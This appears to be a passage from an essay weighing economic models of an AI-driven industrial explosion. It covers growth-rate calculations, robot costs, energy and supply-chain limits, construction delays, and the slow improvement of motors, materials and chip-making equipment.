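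x = A·x + D·x + g·B·x

Here x lists the output of each industry. A gives the materials used per unit of output, D the replacements for worn-out equipment, and B the buildings and machines needed. The output left after materials and replacements becomes new capacity. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find g, the fastest rate at which all industries can grow together.

The table starts with factories that run round the clock and need no paid labour, and adds one cost at a time.

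| Cost added | Growth rate g | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and computers to replace workers | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Twice as much equipment for mining, oil and gas | 0.70 | 12 months |
| A delay of 1 month for equipment and 6 for buildings | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Consumption by people | 0.32 | 26 months |

Binder's calculation holds technology fixed once machines have replaced workers, so motors do not improve at all, yet output still doubles in a year or two. If the calculation is right, the number of devices can grow exponentially even if each device improves slowly. Felten doubts whether machines would get much better at designing machines, but the growth in this calculation doesn't depend on that, because the factories only have to copy existing designs.

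Today's economy could not grow this fast immediately, because it makes too few of the machines that make other machines. Machinery is 1.1% of American output but would be 17% in the fastest-growing economy. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that energy production would take about four years to double after full automation, then roughly two more to double again.

#### Testing the assumptions

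The agreement between Binder and Forethought is weaker evidence than it looks, because Davidson and Hadshar say their first method was suggested by Binder and a colleague. That method compares the same kind of quantities for manufacturing as a whole.

Both estimates also assume robots far better than today's. A robot that works 20 hours a day but takes five times as long as a person does half of a person's daily work. It would earn $20,000 a year by Forethought's second method and take five years to pay back $100,000. Binder's result in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) is less sensitive to speed. He assumes a $30,000 robot that works at human speed around the clock, and the slow robot would do a sixth as much. Making robots and computers ten times as expensive lowers his growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46, which still means a doubling every 18 months. He says a tenfold increase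 in cost would not matter much, but that understates a 40% fall in growth. Slow robots would therefore delay an industrial explosion but probably not prevent it.

Robots that cannot do the work at all are a bigger problem. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also control a robot, and that robot hardware is already good enough. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. This is good evidence that crude hands can do a lot, although the amputees still have the rest of a human body.

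Some tasks might still need people. Binder replies that if people had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, so production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. At one doubling a year, that growth would take a little over four years. He expects machines to take over the remaining tasks by then, but gives no evidence for that timing.

Jones and Tonetti assume that automation continues gradually, and they get a very different result. In their model, the acceleration makes output only 4% higher by 2040 and 19% higher by 2060, because slowly improving workers still do essential tasks. Which forecast is more plausible depends mainly on whether automation becomes complete, and input-output tables can't show whether it will. According to Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Binder shows that an industrial explosion is possible but says very little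 about how likely it is.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* proposes measuring what share of each dollar spent on a product goes to owners of capital rather than workers, across the whole supply chain. This is one way to watch for complete automation, because the share would be close to 100% in an industry that could copy itself without people.

### Suppliers, energy and waiting

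Averages over 398 industries can hide a shortage of one essential part. Power grids depend on a few manufacturers in South Korea and Germany for the special steel inside transformers, and on European forges for the shafts of gas turbines, according to Knowledge at Wharton. When a table groups such suppliers with others, their output appears easy to expand. Politics can also cut off supplies. In July 2026 the United States banned imports of some Chinese humanoid and four-legged robots, and related parts, according to An ninh Thủ đô.

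The current boom in data-centre construction shows how energy and labour can limit growth before robots replace workers. Jim Farley, the chief executive of Ford, told Fortune (2026) that the boom is turning into an energy crisis, which he regards as a labour shortage. Full automation would solve the labour problem but not the energy one. Binder calculates that oil would largely run out by the time the economy had grown fourfold. With solar power and four hours of battery storage, the growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.45. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that four hours of storage is far too little, and Binder agreed.

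Solar power also sets a minimum doubling time, because a factory that runs on solar panels has to collect enough energy to make the panels for the next factory. A reader of Forethought's note pointed out this limit, which is around a year for current panels. Another reader replied that physics allows much shorter doubling times, since duckweed, a water plant that also runs on sunlight, doubles in days.

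Construction delays matter more as growth gets faster. Suppose each unit of equipment makes a units of new equipment a year, which start work after τ years. The growth rate g then satisfies

g = a·e^(−gτ)

If a = 1, growth is 1 without a delay and 0.57 with a one-year delay. With the same delay, doubling a to 2 raises growth only to 0.85. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that output could double every four to eight months if factories dropped offices and other things that only people need, and used cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. At that pace, delays take away much of the gain, and although AI might shorten planning, concrete would still need time to set.

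A broader economic objection is that each extra machine adds less output than the one before. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) notes that explosive growth is very sensitive to this assumption. If output is proportional to K^α, where K is the stock of machines, the growth rate stays constant only when α is exactly 1. Below 1, it falls as K^(α−1), but the fall can be slow. With α = 0.9, the growth rate drops by 21% after the stock has grown tenfold and by half after it has grown a thousandfold. Diminishing returns of this size would end explosive growth, but only after it had transformed the economy.

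In the same essay, Binder asks who would buy all the products, and answers that competing companies and countries would reinvest most of their output to avoid falling behind. This is plausible for an arms race, but less so for an economy that mainly serves consumers.

### Whether AI already improves hardware

AI could also make each device better, but there is much less evidence of this than of AI speeding up software. In February 2026, VerWey still described batteries, motors and sensors as evolving far more slowly than algorithms.

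Materials are the most promising case. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GNoME system predicted 2.2 million new crystals and rated about 380,000 as stable. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the predictions and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. In 2024 the British company Materials Nexus announced a rare-earth-free magnet that it had designed with AI in about three months. The company emphasised the magnet's lower cost and emissions. Such a magnet would make motors cheaper but not necessarily stronger.

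A faster search also cannot remove physical limits. The field of today's neodymium magnets can get less than 5% stronger, so to improve motors much further, AI would have to find a different material or a better arrangement of the motor's parts.

### Computers depend on precise machines

Computing itself relies on sensors and actuators, which are needed to make chips. A lithography machine uses light to print circuit patterns on a silicon wafer, layer by layer. Motors move the wafer while sensors measure its position, and on the most advanced chips, neighbouring layers have to line up to within a few nanometres.

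The history of chips implies that this accuracy improved quickly. If the number of transistors on a chip of fixed size grows at 0.363 a year, the width of each transistor shrinks at half that rate, about 0.18, and the machine's accuracy has to improve at about the same rate. Chips also became larger, so the true rate was somewhat lower, but probably still several times the rates for milling machines (0.034) and motors (0.031). Sensors and actuators can therefore improve fast when the goal is accuracy over a tiny distance and chip makers will pay enormous sums for it, but a robot's knee needs torque, which is harder to increase.

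The supply of lithography machines could limit the growth of computing. TBPN Digest's *Chips or energy* (2026) reports that the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced kind, ships about 50 a year. At that rate, the number of machines in use would grow at most linearly, and faster growth in computing would have to come from better chips or from making more chips with each machine. A new factory also needs 12 to 18 months of adjustment before most of its chips work.

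Readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* argued that advanced chips could prevent production from doubling every year. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, so it could build many more chip factories. He conceded that his tables might hide a chip shortage within a larger industry. Another reader suggested using older chips, which can be made without ASML's most advanced machines.

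Saville (2026) traces the supply chain of data centres further back, to the computer-controlled machine tools that cut precise metal parts, and warns that people skilled at operating these tools are running out. Automation could replace the operators, but the tools themselves have improved almost as slowly as motors.
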